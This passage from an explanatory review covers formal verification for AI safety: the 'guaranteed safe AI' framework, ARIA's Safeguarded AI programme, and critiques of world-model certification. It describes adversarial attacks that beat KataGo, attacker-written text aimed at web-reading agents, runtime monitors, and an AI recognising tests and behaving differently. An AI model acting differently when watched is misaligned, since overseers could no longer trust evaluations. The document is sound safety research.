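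Checking every strategy directly is infeasible, because an opponent with about 200 legal moves at each of 100 turns has some 10²³⁰ possible sequences. A certificate function would reduce the problem to single moves, but its conditions would have to hold across about 10¹⁷² positions. KataGo also uses thousands of network evaluations, linked by a search, to compute each move, whereas the verifiers described earlier handle one network or a short chain of them. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can compute exactly how exploitable a Go policy is.

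Narrower guarantees are possible. Wang and colleagues' first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. They blocked the attack with a rule that lets KataGo pass only when its remaining legal moves all lie in territory that it cannot lose. With this rule, no opponent can beat KataGo through an early pass. When they then trained a new attacker against the protected program, the attacker found the cyclic attack.

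## Proposals to certify general AI agents against a world model

The rules of Go describe KataGo's environment exactly, apart from the opponent's choice of moves. Nobody has such a description for an AI agent that writes software, runs a laboratory or deals with people over the internet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building one, called a world model, and certifying the agent against it, much as researchers certify small policies. Its 17 authors include several verification researchers, among them Abate and Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Reluplex*.

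A "guaranteed safe" AI system, in their terms, comes with three things. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that it fails to do so with at most a stated probability. Certified reinforcement learning already has small versions of all three:

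| Part | CAROL | Racing car | Vancomycert |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A network fitted to the agent's experience, with an error margin | Equations for the car and its LiDAR | An equation for the drug's concentration |
| Specification | Total reward stays above a bound | The car stays 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds | The concentration never exceeds a limit |
| Verifier | CROWN | Verisig | Marabou and Rocq |

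The proposal requires more than any of these systems provides. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The racing car's model did not meet this standard because it left out shiny surfaces.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because deployment may not resemble the tests. For example, people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

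### Grades of world model and guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds the nearest examples from certified reinforcement learning.

| Level | World model | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | CARRL's learned action values |
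| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | CAROL's learned model |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have proposed | – |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Vancomycert's patient equation |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | – |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that no perturbation changes an action |

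A high grade doesn't make a certificate useful, since an unchanged action can still be the wrong one.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-built models to reach level 4 or 5, and they cite 2020 work by Ivanov and colleagues on self-driving cars as an example. Level 3 seems a better fit for the racing car model in that work, because nobody derived its equations from fundamental physics.

Verifiers have grades from 0 to 10, with standard tests near the bottom and automated attacks in the middle. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much the tests have missed, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read, although Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people only need to understand the checker. VSRL's proofs would score about 9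 on this scale, but its world model would score 1, because it is a small network trained to imitate the equations.

Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. Certified reinforcement learning is mostly at level 3, with hand-written rules for limited properties.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), to put these ideas into practice. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act only under verifiable guarantees. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a non-profit was to receive £18 million for the machine learning, and other teams would apply the gatekeeper to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

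ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the machine-learning part because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Ammann wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

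The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents write mathematical models and proofs. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call offering teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026. ARIA also lists active theory projects led by Abate, Komendantskaya and Mirco Giacobbe, who have all worked on the kinds of certificate described earlier. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

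So far, ARIA's work on physical systems has mostly produced models rather than guarantees. One team interviewed over 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The best evidence Ammann offers for the approach comes from an older programme on ordinary software, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In that programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA hopes to develop certified controllers for physical systems later, and it has not announced a certificate for a general AI agent.

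### Foundation world models

A certificate for a fixed world model can become obsolete when the environment changes. In February 2026, Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposed that agents should keep learning, checking and revising a reusable world model while they work. The proposal has four components:

- A program turns a formal specification into the reward from which the agent learns.
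- A verifier checks the policy during training and can reject risky updates.
- The agent keeps estimating how far its model is from the real environment, and where.
- In unfamiliar situations, a language model writes a new world model as a program, which a verifier then checks.

Delgrange's running example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. Suppose the robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered a forklift there. The verifier should therefore mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data.

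One way to do this is to accept a new policy only if it improves on the old one under every model consistent with the data. If the robot has taken the shortcut 100 times without meeting a forklift, a model in which forklifts appear on 3% of trips is still plausible at the 95% level, so the new policy would have to be safe in that model too.

For the fourth component, Delgrange suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification, but a program that leaves out the forklifts would pass more easily than one that includes them. Only new experience in the warehouse can expose the omission. Delgrange acknowledges that errors in the model or specification can grow as the loop repeats, and that verification may be too slow for repeated use.

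This is a vision paper with no experiments. It cites separate work on most of the components, but nobody has yet shown the full loop running in an open environment.

### The case against accurate world models

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees of this kind cannot be achieved in the near term. Dickson writes that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, but the most serious threats from AI involve bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can describe that precisely.

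Dickson's example of a successful proof is the verification of the Perseverance rover's landing software, which engineers carried out before the rover reached Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the code but not the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, and about half of all Mars missions have failed. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

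Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying that a machine for making DNA poses little risk of harm. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at the same resolution. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that such proposals are like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

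On the internet, a chatbot's developer cannot know whose beliefs to model, because an answer could end up in a private email or a political speech. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that even software can be impossible to model completely, because a program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might contact.

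An agent that reads web pages also has no natural perturbation set. An attacker can write any text, so limiting the change to a radius ε would leave out most attacks.

### Conservative models, narrow domains and fallbacks

A world model doesn't have to predict what will happen if it can rule out enough outcomes, so Dickson's standard is too high in this respect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to cover all of them, just as a robustness certificate covers every observation in a perturbation set.

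This caution restricts what the system may do. Suppose a pedestrian stands two metres from a car's path, and the car must be able to stop before the pedestrian could reach it. If people move at no more than 2 metres per second, the car has one second to stop. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, and ignoring reaction time, it may drive at up to 29 kilometres per hour. If the model also allows for a sprint at 8 metres per second, the limit falls to about 7 kilometres per hour. For a chatbot, the verifier might be able to approve almost nothing if the model included a realistic range of human reactions.

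Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most an ε probability of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that takes 10,000 steps, a 99% guarantee requires ε to be about one in a million. Supporting that figure with data alone would take about three million error-free steps.

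Narrower tasks make the problem easier. The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places. A reader defending the proposal against Dickson points out that such checks don't require a simulated human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but a list of them cannot cover a dangerous sequence nobody has seen before. Stephen Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems so their safety can be verified, starting with the infrastructure that AI might attack.

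Dalrymple and colleagues rely on monitors for situations the model doesn't cover. The monitors check the model's assumptions during operation and switch to a backup with a smaller safety specification if an assumption fails. This suits a car, which can usually slow down and stop. It offers less protection for actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a file or sending money.

Dalrymple and colleagues also make two more general arguments. The first is that an AI would need an accurate understanding of the world to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner only needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to bound everything the agent might do. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of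 human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

Proponents also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be false, but they are easier to check. For example, if a proof assumes that there are no shiny walls, an engineer can look for them.

### When proofs become cheap

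In his 2024 reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. The forecast about theorem proving was right. Dickson had also accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he expected it to help much less with modelling and specification.

Recent results fit his distinction. In October 2026, LLM2Cert's language models found certificates for most of its control problems, but people had supplied the equations and the properties to prove. A certificate based on a wrong equation would have been just as easy to find and check.

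The same limit applies to software, where formal proofs work best. In August 2026, Proofcraft completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, prevents applications on a common type of processor from learning information without permission (Proofcraft, 2026). This was the last step in proving that the kernel isolates applications from one another, but the result still depends on a published list of assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware.

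Proofs that are easy to produce make some models more practical. Engineers can verify a policy against many possible environments instead of one, and repeat the proof whenever they revise the model. AI can also draft world models and look for cases missing from a specification. But a model's accuracy still depends on observation or established science, and samples alone cannot rule out a sufficiently rare event.

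Ammann expects that, as proving scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA's programme therefore also funds research on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. The vancomycin controller's specification limits only overdoses, so those people would also have to decide how much treatment is enough.
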